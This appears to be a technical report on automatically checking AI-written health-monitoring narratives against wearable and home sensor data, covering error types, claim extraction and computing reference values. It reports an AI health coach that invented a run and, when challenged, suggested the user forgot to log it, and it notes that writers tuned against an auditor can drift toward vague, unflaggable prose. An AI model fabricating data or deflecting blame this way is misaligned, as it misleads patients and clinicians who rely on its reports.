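# Automatic fact-checking of AI-written monitoring reports against sensor data

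## Written reports from medical sensors and the errors left in them

Wearables, bedside monitors and home sensors produce far more readings than a clinician or patient can look through, so language models are now used to turn those readings into short written reports, or monitoring narratives. Some statements in these narratives do not match the readings. Automatic fact-checking uses a computer program to compare a narrative with the sensor data behind it. A deterministic auditor is a program that does this by picking out each claim, recomputing the corresponding quantity from the data by fixed rules, and flagging the claims that disagree.

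*X-BCD* (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026) describes software that looks for lasting changes in the daily habits of people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that in some patients comes before dementia. Civitarese and Bettini tested it on 12 to 30 months of data from the homes of 17 patients, using a sleep-sensing mat, a smartwatch and a temperature sensor above the cooktop. The software writes a summary for neurologists, who otherwise see these patients only at occasional visits.

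The software first reduces each day's readings to a few numbers, called derived features, such as hours of deep sleep, steps taken or minutes of cooktop use. An algorithm then searches for dates, at least 90 days apart, when these features shift and stay shifted. Within each of the resulting periods, a second algorithm groups similar days, and each group represents a routine, such as ordinary weekday nights. For each routine, the software records the average day, the spread around that average and the share of days the routine covers. Finally, it compares the routines before and after each change date and labels them stable, drifting, novel, disappeared, split or merged.

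These labels depend on the software's settings. When a routine has exactly one counterpart after the change date, the software computes a drift score from three components, each between 0 and 1, which measure how far the average day moved and how much the routine's share of days and its spread changed. Each component has a weight of 0.33, and a score of 0.25 or more means "drifting". Components of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 give 0.264, so the routine is labeled as drifting. If the last component were 0.2, the score would be 0.231 and the routine would be labeled as stable. Civitarese and Bettini varied their thresholds and sensibly chose values around which the results changed little, but a sentence such as "the sleep routine has changed" is still true or false only relative to those values, so a reader needs to know them to check it.

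A language model starts writing only after these steps. The Milan team used MedGemma 27B, which Google trained on medical material, and ran it on the team's own server for privacy. The model turns each average day into a short paragraph. A fixed template joins the "before" and "after" paragraphs to the change label, and the team uses a second prompt to request a summary of the trend, a more detailed account of each routine and some cautious remarks on what the change might mean. The model never receives the raw logs, so it has less opportunity to describe a pattern that did not appear in the statistical analysis.

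Civitarese and Bettini think this design reduces hallucinations substantially, though they did not measure the reduction. They still expect some residual hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that survive a system's own precautions, because generative models choose words partly by chance. In one sentence on future work, they propose "deterministic fact-checking layers that automatically audit narratives against raw sensor values", but they did not build one.

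A sample paragraph in the same paper contains an inconsistency that such a layer could catch. It describes a patient who sleeps about 8 hours a night, with 3.66 hours of light sleep, 1.77 hours of REM sleep and 4.34 hours of deep sleep. These add up to 9.77 hours, more than the 8.75 hours the patient reportedly spends in bed. Averaging over many nights does not explain the gap, because the average times in each sleep stage must add up to the average total sleep over the same nights. Light and deep sleep alone total exactly 8.00 hours, so some step may have counted REM sleep twice. The paragraph alone does not show whether the error came from the model or from the data it was given.

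The neurologists on the project checked a random selection of the finished descriptions against a dashboard of the patients' sensor data and found support for every one. This is mildly reassuring, but the paper doesn't say how many they checked. The sleep paragraph is also an intermediate text that the model uses to write the final description, so the neurologists may never have seen anything like it.

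### From a reading to a sentence

Monitoring narratives are produced in several steps. A device first records raw sensor values, each with a timestamp. A program computes derived features from many raw values, then uses the features to infer events, which are things that happened at a particular time, such as a drop in blood oxygen or a change of habit. A language model then describes the features and events in words. The program can also infer events first and compute features from them. In X-BCD, peaks in the temperature above a gas cooktop count as cooking events, and the software then adds up events and minutes for each part of the day.

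Take an imaginary patient who cooks lunch for 30 minutes on every day of a 30-day month. Something can go wrong at each step:

- Raw value: the sensor's clock runs an hour slow, so a lunch that starts at 12:30 enters the log at 11:30 and counts as morning cooking.
- Derived feature: the battery is dead for nine days and the program enters zero minutes for each of them. The monthly average falls from 30 minutes to 21.
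- Event: the patient turns off the flame for a while between two dishes, and the peak detector counts two meals.
- Sentence: the model receives the correct average of 30 minutes and writes 13, or adds that the patient's memory is getting worse.

The dead battery matters most for the design of an auditor. The sentence "average cooking time fell to 21 minutes" matches the stored feature, so a checker that compares narratives with stored features will pass it. A checker that uses the raw temperature readings will find data for only 21 of the 30 days, with an average cooking time of 30 minutes on those days. This is the best argument for auditing against raw values, as Civitarese and Bettini propose. Such an audit can't catch the slow clock's error, because the raw record itself is wrong and a narrative that matches it will pass.

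Raw values are also harder to get than they might seem. The smartwatch in the Milan study estimates stairs climbed and activity intensity by its own methods, and the mat supplies sleep stages that an algorithm has already inferred from the sensor signal. An audit of these quantities would in practice start from the manufacturer's output. The cooktop temperature is much closer to a raw reading.

### Hallucinations and other errors

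*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual definition of "hallucination" as generated content that is unsupported by its source, inconsistent with it, or impossible to verify from it. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain.

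In monitoring, the source is the sensor record, so a hallucination is a claim that the record contradicts or does not support. If the model made up "She was on holiday that week", the sentence is a hallucination even if she really was on holiday. The statement about morning cooking in the slow clock example is not a hallucination, although it is false, because the record supports it.

An auditor needs to divide errors more finely, because different errors need different checks. Suppose a home oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, recorded a saturation below 90 percent from 02:10 to 02:52 on a Tuesday, with a low of 86 percent and no other drop that week.

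| Error | Example | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "Oxygen fell to 81 percent on Tuesday." | Look up the lowest reading |
| Wrong time or duration | "Oxygen dipped for a few minutes." | Measure how long the readings stayed below 90 percent |
| Invented event | "A second fall followed on Thursday." | Search Thursday's readings and confirm that the sensor was working |
| Omission | The narrative covers sleep and heart rate and never mentions the fall. | Start from the data and search the text |
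| Unsupported cause | "Sleep apnoea caused the fall." | Find evidence for the cause, which an oximeter alone does not provide |
| Misplaced certainty | "The fall was harmless." | Judge how strong a conclusion the readings allow |

Wrong numbers often appear in comparisons. Cheng, Han and Sun, who work at Eight Sleep, give an example from the company's sleep reports in *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (2026). The model wrote that a user had slept 5 hours 47 minutes, "down 1h 38m" from average. The user's average was 6 hours 56 minutes, so the real drop was 1 hour 9 minutes. In their tests, the share of wrong numbers ranged from almost zero to 54 percent, depending on the model and how much of the analysis it had to do itself.

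Duration errors should be a separate class because a report can state an abnormal value correctly and still mislead about how long it lasted. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) uses one measure for single readings beyond a threshold and another for deviations that persist for more than 30 minutes. By that standard, the 42-minute fall in the table is a sustained event, and describing it as "a few minutes" is a serious mistake. The benchmark concerns time series from patient monitoring, so its definitions apply to sensor data with little adjustment.

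*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber, 2026) gives the clearest examples of errors of interpretation. It studies summaries of menstrual-health records of the kind a wearable produces. A summary that suggests endometriosis based on mild cramps gives an unsupported cause. "Your cycle is irregular" is misplaced certainty when the data justify only "may be irregular", and so is "This is completely normal" after an ambiguous drop in heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. The paper sorts errors into five classes, which differ in places from the division above. For instance, it counts a dropped confidence score as an omission, whereas this report treats that as misplaced certainty and uses "omission" for an important event that goes unmentioned. A program generated the paper's 500 records, each covering a single day, so the examples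 illustrate these errors well but are poor evidence of how often they occur with real sensors.

Reports can also suggest causes without enough evidence. Cheng and colleagues show a report that mentioned stress, late caffeine and alcohol alongside a poor night's sleep, without the logged evidence that their system's rules require. Zhu and colleagues call it epistemic overreach when an explanation implies more than the sensor evidence justifies, even if every number in it is correct.

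An auditor can return different verdicts on a claim that fails. The claim is contradicted if the data refute it. It is unverifiable if the data needed to check it are missing, as would happen with a claim about Thursday's oxygen level if the patient had left the oximeter in a drawer. It is out of scope if no sensor quantity could settle it, which is usually the case for claims about causes. An omission gets none of these verdicts because there is no claim to judge.

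### What "deterministic" guarantees

A deterministic auditor returns the same verdict when given the same narrative, sensor record, rules, and settings. If a watch uploads a missing night of data two days late, the record changes, and the auditor may correctly return a different verdict.

Because the check is repeatable, a clinician who doubts a verdict can run it again and follow the arithmetic, and a developer who corrects a rule can rerun last year's narratives to see which verdicts change. But a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. An auditor that counts days without readings as days without cooking will confirm the false drop in cooking time to 21 minutes on every run.

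The same reasoning applies to the system that writes the narrative, so Civitarese and Bettini's explanation of residual hallucinations seems incomplete. Random word choice is one source of error, but a language model with the randomness switched off can still write a wrong sentence, and will write the same one each time. If REM sleep did enter the sample paragraph twice because of a badly defined feature, the language model did not cause that error.

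*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that works without a language model. It breaks a summary and the patient's health record into single propositions and compares them one by one, using a numerical measure of similarity and rules for negation, implication, chronological order and numbers. The paper uses MIMIC-III, a large collection of hospital data. The approach only partly carries over to sensors, because a checker can look up a prescribed dose in a hospital record, while the average heart rate over the last thirty nights may not exist anywhere until the auditor computes it. The auditor then compares the claim with this computed result, which is called the reference value.

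The alternative is a model-based verifier, which uses a language model or another trained model to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. A person can read an auditor's rules and see why a claim failed. This difference matters more than repeatability, because a small trained classifier with fixed weights also returns the same answer every time.

Precision and recall measure how well either kind of checker works. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags. For an auditor, the catch rate is its recall over all the false or unsupported claims in the narratives. Suppose a hundred narratives contain 1,000 claims, of which 40 are false, and an auditor flags 50 claims, of which 30 are false. Its precision is 60 percent and its catch rate is 75 percent. Ten false claims reach the reader unflagged, and 20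 correct claims are flagged. An auditor that flagged every claim would have a perfect catch rate but a precision of 4 percent, so people would soon stop using it.

(Recall has a second meaning in this field. The remote-monitoring benchmark uses it for the share of events in the data that a narrative mentions, which measures the writer and not the checker.)

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone only has to review the flags. Measuring the catch rate requires someone to find all 40 false claims, including those that no program flagged.

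### Complaints about Google Health

Public evidence about consumer products falls far short of that standard, but it does show that the problem is current. Google's health coach, an AI feature for owners of its Fitbit trackers, comments on their sleep, exercise and other data. Patel and Thng (2025), who work at Google, explain in *How we are building the personal health coach* that one software agent fetches and analyses the sensor data, writing code where necessary, while another holds the conversation. They report an evaluation with over a million human annotations and more than 100,000 hours of human work, so any errors users now find remain despite considerable precautions. Google labels the product as a wellness tool and not a medical device.

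The best-documented case occurred before the general release of Google's Health Coach began on 19 May 2026. Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) describes how Will Sattelberg, a reviewer at 9to5Google, received a report that correctly mentioned the previous night's sleep and a recent workout, but also mentioned a five-mile run that never took place. When Sattelberg objected, the coach's reply acknowledged that the run was made up but suggested that Sattelberg might have forgotten to record one. OSNews also quotes Sattelberg as saying that the run stayed on the app's home screen, although the account had no record of it.

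By August there were many more complaints, and TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* collected some from social media. Users reported that the app had recorded 5 a.m. runs that never happened and logged folding laundry as swimming. One user received an analysis of their running form and wrote that the tracker has no way of measuring it. Another took the tracker off for a couple of hours, and the app logged sleep with no heartbeat. Google had not answered the site's questions when the article appeared. In early September, TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’* reported complaints about workouts that changed at random and food logs that listed far too many calories for eggs and too few for Greek yogurt. The site noted that a recent update let users hide the AI tool altogether.

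Google released another update in October that dealt with the coach's memory, among other things. Stinson (2026) reports in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* that some users were still unhappy at the end of November, although by then part of the criticism was about advice that was accurate but useless.

These stories do not establish an error rate. Most are posts by annoyed customers, and journalists picked the striking ones. The articles do not compare the posts with the users' sensor data or give the number of correct summaries the coach produced in the same months.

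The complaints also differ in what an auditor could do about them. Sattelberg's run is easy to catch, because the narrative mentions a workout and a simple lookup would show that the account contains none. Catching the hours of sleep without a heartbeat requires a rule that treats missing heart-rate readings as a sign that the tracker was off the wrist. Wrong calorie counts come from a food database or from the model's own estimate, so no sensor on the wrist can correct them. The laundry recorded as a swim is harder to catch. The software probably made that mistake when it classified the arm movements, before a language model wrote the report, so the swim would be in the workout log and an auditor that relied on the log would confirm it. To catch the error, a program would have to check the motion readings themselves for signs of swimming.

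## Extracting checkable claims from the text

Before a program can compare an English sentence with a log of readings, it has to turn the sentence into records with fixed fields. Each record gives the quantity to compute, the period to compute it over and the expected result.

The hospital checker in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation*, by Musarrat Zeba and colleagues, represents each claim as a tuple with four fields, (*e*, *a*, *v*, *t*). The entity *e* is what the claim is about, such as a drug or a laboratory test. The attribute *a* is the aspect described, such as the dosage, *v* is its value, and *t* is the time. Unlike the name of the heart drug metoprolol alone, the tuple "metoprolol, dosage, 50 mg daily, on discharge" can be true or false, and a program can search the patient's record for it.

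The same four fields suit sensor data, but the attribute matters more there. In a monitoring narrative, the entity is usually a measured quantity such as heart rate, and the attribute is a calculation, such as the overnight mean or the number of minutes below a threshold. If the extractor picks the wrong attribute, the auditor computes the wrong quantity and returns a firm verdict on a claim that isn't in the narrative.

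### From a sentence to tuples

Zeba and colleagues run the same steps on the summary and on the patient's health record. Their program first splits the text into sentences. Named-entity recognition software then marks the names of diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory tests. Because writers use different names for the same thing, the program replaces each name with an entry from a standard vocabulary: SNOMED CT for clinical terms, RxNorm for drugs, and LOINC for laboratory tests and other measurements. In a monitoring narrative, "SpO2" and "blood oxygen" would map to the same entry. A home system would need to add its own entries for things like cooktop use.

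The program finds the attribute by searching for phrases such as "diagnosed with" or "started on" and for grammatical patterns that link them to the entity. It takes the value from nearby words. The value may be a number with a unit, a label such as "elevated", or a phrase such as "twice daily". Times come from dates, from expressions such as "on day 2", and from the structure of the document, since a hospital stay has a known admission and discharge. The program places these times on one timeline for each patient. When a sentence combines several facts, the program produces a separate tuple for each.

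Suppose a narrative about a patient with a home oximeter contains this sentence: "Oxygen saturation fell below 90 percent for 42 minutes early on Tuesday, with a low of 86, and did not do so again that week, while average overnight heart rate rose from 58 last week to 64." It yields five tuples:

| Entity | Attribute | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | Time below 90 percent | 42 minutes | Tuesday, midnight to 6 a.m. |
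| Oxygen saturation | Lowest reading | 86 percent | Tuesday, midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Oxygen saturation | Number of falls below 90 percent | 0 | After Tuesday's fall, to Sunday |
| Heart rate | Overnight mean | 58 beats per minute | Last week |
| Heart rate | Overnight mean | 64 beats per minute | This week |

Much of the information in this table is missing from the sentence. The 86 and the 64 have no units, and "do so" refers to a threshold from an earlier clause. Only the contrast with "last week" shows that 64 belongs to this week. "Early" has no exact limits, so someone has to decide that it means midnight to 6 a.m. "Rose" needs no tuple of its own because it follows from the last two rows, but "rose by 6" would need one if the sentence did not give the two averages.

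### How much the extraction gets right

Two clinicians judged the propositions extracted from an annotated subset of the 104 summaries that Zeba and colleagues used, though the paper does not give the subset's size. They found 95.8 percent of the extracted propositions correct. The extraction covered 92.9 percent of the propositions in the clinicians' reference set, and 91.5 percent matched exactly in all four fields. Common errors were missing times, names cut off in the wrong place, values attached to the wrong attribute, and missed propositions.

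These figures are good, but the errors add up over a whole document. The 104 summaries contained 3,786 propositions, or about 36 each. At the reported rates, an average summary would produce one or two wrong tuples and lose two or three claims. Later checks can't recover a lost claim, so if the extractor missed false claims as often as true ones, 92.9 percent coverage would mean that even perfect checks could catch only about 93 percent of false claims.

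The clinicians also reviewed the propositions before the checker used them, to reduce noise and make sure the tuples captured the clinical context. The system was therefore not fully automatic, and its overall scores may be better than the program would achieve alone. The results apply only partly to monitoring narratives. A narrative about a few sensors has a much smaller vocabulary than a discharge summary, which should make extraction easier. But missing times, one of the common errors, would be a bigger problem, because a heart rate of 64 without a date might match the data from one night and contradict the data from the next.

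Language models can extract claims without hand-written patterns, but they leave similar gaps. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) used four models to split 2,168 clinical notes into single facts. Some models produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. Almost all of GPT-4o's facts were correct, but clinicians who examined 20 notes in detail found only one complete set of facts. The nursing notes are most like monitoring narratives because they are brief, timed updates on a patient's condition. GPT-4o's facts covered about 92 percent of their content, as judged by GPT-4o itself. That is close to the coverage of Zeba's rules, although the two studies measured it differently. Models released since 2024 probably miss less.

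Splitting sentences into single claims can also create errors. *VeriFact* (2025) checks hospital text written by a language model against the patient's health record. Its verdicts agreed with clinicians' verdicts 92.7 percent of the time when it judged whole sentences and 88.8 percent when it judged single claims. Single claims carry less context, and the paper also points to sentences that link several things to several others. For example, "Heart rate and oxygen were abnormal on Monday and Thursday" may describe four abnormal results or only two, so splitting it requires a guess. A model-based verifier can avoid the guess by judging the whole sentence, but a deterministic auditor has to split it because each calculation needs one quantity and one period.

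### Keyword rules, mapping back and structured output

The simplest alternative is to look for keywords. In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, a summary gets credit for reporting an abnormal event if it names the right vital sign together with an explicit sign of abnormality, as in "high blood pressure". This rule is deterministic and anyone can inspect it, but it doesn't check values or times. On one day in the data, a dementia patient's systolic blood pressure reached 188 mmHg at 14:36 and was still 178 at 17:55. The summary gave a peak of 150 and placed the episode between 13:00 and 13:30, but the rule still counts the event as mentioned because the summary contains the right words.

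Keyword rules also favor particular wording. One of the benchmark's three prompts specified exact sentences for abnormal readings, and these sentences automatically satisfy the rule. A model given a different prompt could describe the same event correctly in words the rule does not cover.

Patterns that also capture the number are more useful, and they stay deterministic. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, tested such patterns on 1,342 Portuguese reports of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The task was to find two kinds of pressure measurement and the artery each belonged to. The patterns found 73 percent of the measurements with a precision of 83 percent, while the better language models found about 88 percent with a precision of 87 percent. Typing errors such as "0, 75" and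 "089" are one reason for the gap, since a model can often tell what the writer meant. Patterns should do better on AI-written monitoring reports because language models make few typing errors, but this is a guess, and the cardiologists' reports show that even a simple number can be written in many ways.

Another approach uses a second call to a language model to map the text back to the data fields it came from. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, Maliha and Kabir (2026) started with 1,190 heart patients' records, each with 11 fields such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. A model turned each record into a short clinical report, then compared the report with the record and corrected any mistakes it found. It then extracted the 11 values from the corrected report, and a program compared them with the originals. Categories had to match exactly,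 and numbers had to be within 0.5. The consistency score is the percentage of fields that match.

The average score was 94.61 percent, and only 55 records, or 4.6 percent, scored below 90. These results sound better than they are, because a record with one mismatch among its 11 fields still scores 90.9 percent. Only 539 records were perfect, so 596, or half of the total, had exactly one mismatch. The score also doesn't show whether a mismatch came from the writing or the extraction.

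Mapping the text back to data fields can also hide errors. A sample report in the paper describes a woman with "chest pain classified as type 4, indicative of typical angina". In the usual coding of this dataset, type 4 means the patient has no such symptoms, and typical angina is type 1. If an extractor copies the 4, its output will match the record even though the sentence is wrong. The same report describes her blood pressure of 138 mmHg as "slightly elevated". None of the 11 fields holds such a judgment, so the comparison doesn't check it.

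In this design, only the comparison and the steps after it are deterministic, because an update to the model can change the claims it extracts. Storing the extracted claims with the narrative is a sensible compromise, because anyone can then repeat the rest of the audit on the same input.

A program can also check part of the extraction. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) uses a prompt for extracting five vital signs that requires the exact source text along with each number and unit. An auditor can search the narrative for that text and reject any claim whose source is missing. Morgado and colleagues tried a similar check, which made little difference and slightly lowered precision for some models. It discarded values that the models had extracted correctly from misspelled source text. The check also can't find claims that the extractor missed.

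Claims are easier to extract if the writing system has to list them in a fixed format. Cheng and colleagues require their sleep reports to include separate fields for the chosen metric, the possible causes and the text shown to the user. A program can read the metric and the causes directly, so the audit stays deterministic. It can also reject reports that break the format, as about a third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reports did with one of the prompts and none did with another.

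A report can follow the format and still contain false claims. In the Eight Sleep report that overstated a drop in sleep, the wrong figure was in a text field, where a format check could not find it. A model might also list the correct figure in one field and write a different one in the prose. The auditor therefore has to match every number in the prose to a listed claim, unless a template produces the prose from the list.

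Strict formats can reduce a model's precision. When Morgado and colleagues forced the GPT-OSS model to follow a fixed format word by word, its precision fell from 87 to 66 percent in the simplest setup. The model was reading reports, not writing them, but the result is a reason to retest a writing system after adding such a constraint. For a new monitoring product, structured output with a check on the prose still looks like the best choice, but an auditor that receives narratives from someone else's system has to extract the claims itself.

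### What happened with basketball reports

Researchers have used extraction to measure the accuracy of computer-written text for almost a decade, mostly on sports reports. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush used summaries of basketball games and the tables of statistics behind them in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017). They represented each claim as a record with three fields, such as (Miami Heat, 95, points). A small trained model takes each pair of a name and a value in a sentence and predicts the relation between them, if there is one. Their accuracy score, relation generation, is the share of extracted records that also appear in the table.

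Checking a report by extracting its claims assumes that extracting facts is much easier than writing a good report. One extractor was over 90 percent accurate, but it found only about 60 percent of the relations that the tables supported. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) still counts 11 studies that used metrics based on this kind of extraction.

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, compared an automatic accuracy metric with checks by careful human readers, who found 418 errors in 21 computer-written game reports. An extended version of the metric caught 34 percent of the wrong numbers, 39 percent of the wrong names and none of the other errors. Earlier papers had reported scores above 90 percent on this metric, so a system could score well even if the metric missed most of its errors.

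Many failures occurred because the text and the table gave facts in different forms. For example, the table listed points per quarter, so it had no entry for the metric to compare with a half-time score. This problem arises constantly with sensor data, and an auditor can compute the missing figure only if the extractor has identified the calculation the sentence implies.

A competition the following year produced better methods. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, report that the best automatic entry caught 69 percent of the errors with a precision of 76 percent. It used fixed rules to write true sentences from the game data, selected the ones most similar to the sentence under test, and had a trained language model mark the errors. Another entry, the one most like a deterministic auditor, extracted claims, added missing details such as the player's name, and queried the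 data. It caught 8 percent of all errors and about 21 percent of the wrong numbers.

One weak entry is not enough to reject the method, and this one mainly targeted numbers. Still, basketball tables contain only 39 types of record, so the result suggests that a narrow subject does not necessarily make extraction easy. Every automatic entry missed the same 84 of the 622 errors in the test. Comparisons, which are also common in monitoring narratives, were involved in 26 of those errors, such as one team "out-scoring" another 28 to 28.

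Recent evaluations often skip extraction and have a language model mark incorrect words directly. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found only moderate agreement between models and skilled human annotators on tasks of this kind, but the models made errors at a similar rate to skilled crowdworkers and cost much less. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), GPT-5.1 compares each text with its source data and labels errors as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other, and a second model repeats the evaluation as a check. These model-based verifiers can handle half-time scores and loose wording, but they produce no tuple, so a clinician who doubts a result cannot see which quantity the checker looked up.

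### Sentences that are hard to extract

Pronouns cause trouble for an extractor that works sentence by sentence, because the quantity they refer to may be named in an earlier sentence. "It rose again on Friday" could be about heart rate or temperature. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a claim-extraction prompt that requires each claim to avoid pronouns and vague references, make sense on its own and include a date. These are good rules for any extractor, but following them still requires working out what "it" means. A program can do this by always choosing the last quantity mentioned, but that choice will sometimes be wrong. Instructing the writing system not to use pronouns for measured quantities is safer, though it makes the prose slightly wooden.

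Vague quantities often produce a tuple, with "slightly raised" in the value field, but no calculation returns that phrase. The auditor needs a table that translates such words into numbers, and people will disagree about its contents. The remote-monitoring benchmark counts systolic pressure as normal up to 140 mmHg, so the 138 in the heart patient's report would not be raised, but American guidelines since 2017 have counted 130 and above as high. The basketball annotators occasionally disagreed about whether a player had "led" the team, because the word can refer to points alone or to overall performance.

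Comparisons often leave out the baseline. "Her heart rate is up" could mean up from yesterday, from last week, from her own long-term average or from what is normal at her age, and the claim may be true for one baseline and false for another. The writing system usually has the baseline. The data that Cheng and colleagues show for one night include the comparison period, 9 to 23 February, alongside a fall in heart rate variability from 41.3 to 34.2 milliseconds. If the system passes those dates on with the narrative, the auditor can use them to check the claim. Otherwise the auditor should mark the baseline as missing rather than pick whichever one makes the claim true.

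Zeba and colleagues detect negation with cue words such as "no", "not", "denies", "without" and "ruled out", but these can mislead. "Heart rate did not rise until Thursday" contains "not" but still asserts a rise on Thursday. "Oxygen failed to recover by morning" is negative but contains none of the listed words. If the extractor gets the polarity wrong, the auditor will confirm false claims and flag true ones, which is worse than missing them.

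Ranges can be ambiguous even when every number is clear. "Heart rate was between 58 and 72 overnight" may give the lowest and highest readings, or the range the heart rate usually stayed in. A single reading of 95 would contradict the first meaning but not the second. A poorly written extraction pattern may also misread punctuation, parsing "58-72" as 58 and minus 72 or treating a blood pressure of 120/80 as a fraction.

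Sentences that produce no tuple are the most worrying, because the auditor never checks them. "She had a rather restless week" contains no number, date or clear quantity, so an audit can miss it entirely. Evaluations can miss such sentences too. Cheng and colleagues exclude reports with no extracted numeric claims from their rate of wrong numbers, which is reasonable for that measure but means that vague reports do not count against a model. A developer who keeps adjusting a writing system to get fewer flags may end up with narratives that are harder to fault but less useful.

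An auditor can reduce this risk by flagging every number that belongs to no tuple and highlighting every sentence that produced no tuple. A clinician can then see that "restless week" was not checked, and does not mistake the absence of a flag for agreement with the data. Some highlighted sentences will be harmless, such as a greeting or advice to charge the watch, but if half the narrative is highlighted, the writing system needs stricter instructions.

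## Computing reference values from sensor data

Suppose a narrative contains the claim "average heart rate last night was 60". After the extractor splits the claim into an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, the auditor computes its own average from the sensor record. Averaging is simple, but the auditor first has to select and clean the readings, and each choice it makes can change the result.

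### From readings to one number

The auditor needs the right patient, channel and time window. A device's serial number does not reliably identify the patient, because a home kit may move between households and a sensor above a cooktop responds to whoever is cooking. Civitarese and Bettini reduced this problem by recruiting only people who lived alone, but lunch made by a visiting daughter would still be attributed to the patient. The channel can also be ambiguous. Someone who wears a smartwatch and sleeps on a sensor mat may have two heart-rate records for the same night, and these rarely match exactly.

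"Last night" usually spans two calendar dates. A fixed window from midnight to 6 a.m. is simple, but it lasts seven hours on the night the clocks go back, so the auditor should store timestamps in universal time with the local offset. The alternative is to use the hours when the patient was asleep, but the reference value then depends on the device's estimate of when sleep began.

If a reference value uses data from two devices, their clocks have to agree. *Performance of a commercial multi-sensor wearable (Fitbit Charge HR)* (2020) compared a Fitbit with sleep-laboratory equipment in children and excluded some participants because their two recordings could not be aligned. A program can often estimate the offset between the clocks by shifting one heart-rate series in time until it best matches the other.

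Two measures can share a unit but describe different quantities. Heart rate variability, for example, has two common measures, both in milliseconds. RMSSD is the square root of the average squared difference between consecutive intervals between heartbeats, while SDNN is the standard deviation of all the intervals. If the intervals alternated between 900 and 1,000 milliseconds, RMSSD would be 100 and SDNN would be 50. An auditor that computes the wrong measure will mark a correct sentence as wrong, and checking the units won't catch the error.

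After removing artefacts and dealing with gaps, which are discussed below, the auditor aggregates the remaining readings. If a patient slept eight hours on Monday with an average heart rate of 60 and two hours on Tuesday with an average of 70, the average of the two nights is 65, but the average of all the minutes is 62. An ordinary average can be far off for clock times on either side of midnight. Bedtimes of 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., written as 23 and 1, average to 12, or noon. Civitarese and Bettini avoid this by placing each time on a 24-hour circle and storing its sine and cosine, which puts the average at midnight.

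Maximums also need care, because the highest single-beat rate, the highest one-minute average and the highest five-minute average are different numbers. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a language model answers questions about heart signals by calling fixed analysis tools. The system gave 53 wrong answers to questions about the highest heart rate over a monitoring period, the second most common type of failure, even though the tools do ordinary arithmetic.

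A claim such as "higher than usual" needs a personal baseline, for instance the median of the previous 28 nights with enough data. The night in question should stay out of it. If nine nights average 58 and the tenth is 68, the rise is 10 beats per minute against the earlier nights but only 9 against all ten. Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, also took account of how much each person normally varies. They computed

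*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

where *x* is the night's value, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of that person's nights within 30 days. With a mean of 58, a night at 64 gives a *z* of 3 for someone whose standard deviation is 2, but only 1 for someone whose standard deviation is 6. Civitarese and Bettini standardize their features over the patient's entire record. That suits a study that looks back over finished data, but an auditor checking a report from March should not use readings from April, or its verdict could change every time the watch uploads.

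### Several answers to "heart rate last night"

Even with perfect readings, the value computed for overnight heart rate depends on which part of the night the calculation covers, so there is no single correct value. According to *Revisiting nocturnal heart rate and heart rate variability in insomnia* (2021), heart rate usually falls from the start of sleep towards the middle and tends to rise during REM sleep and on waking.

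Manufacturers calculate resting heart rate from different parts of the day or night. Dial and colleagues compared five consumer wearables with a chest strap that detects the heart's electrical signal, using 536 nights of data from 13 healthy adults. Polar's watch averages only the first four hours of sleep, while Garmin's reports the lowest 30-minute average in 24 hours. WHOOP's wristband gives extra weight to the last period of deep sleep. Researchers use other definitions. *Measure by measure* (Speed, Arneil and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest reading after at least four minutes of inactivity. *Deviations from normal bedtimes are associated with short-term increases* (2020) uses a separate median for each hour of sleep, and *Analysis of Diurnal Variations in Heart Rate* (2022) fits a smooth curve to the night and takes its lowest point.

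A hypothetical patient sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., with hourly average heart rates of 66, 62, 58, 56, 54, 56, 58 and 62 beats per minute. The lowest half hour averages 53, and the lowest minute after a period of stillness is 50.

| Definition | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole night | Chest-strap reference in Dial and colleagues | 59 |
| Average of the first four hours of sleep | Polar Grit X Pro | 60.5 |
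| Average from midnight to 6 a.m. | A simple fixed window | 57.3 |
| Lowest 30-minute average in 24 hours | Garmin Fenix 6 | 53 |
| Lowest minute after four minutes of inactivity | Speed and colleagues | 50 |
| Average weighted towards the last deep sleep | WHOOP 4.0 | Unknown without WHOOP's weights |

All of these are defensible. An auditor that can choose among them after reading the claim could find support for almost any figure from 50 to 60, so someone has to set the definition before the audit. It should include the channel, window, cleaning rules, aggregation, minimum amount of data and a version number. The writing system should use the same definition and, ideally, state it in the sentence. "Heart rate averaged 59 over the whole night" is much easier to check than "resting heart rate was 59".

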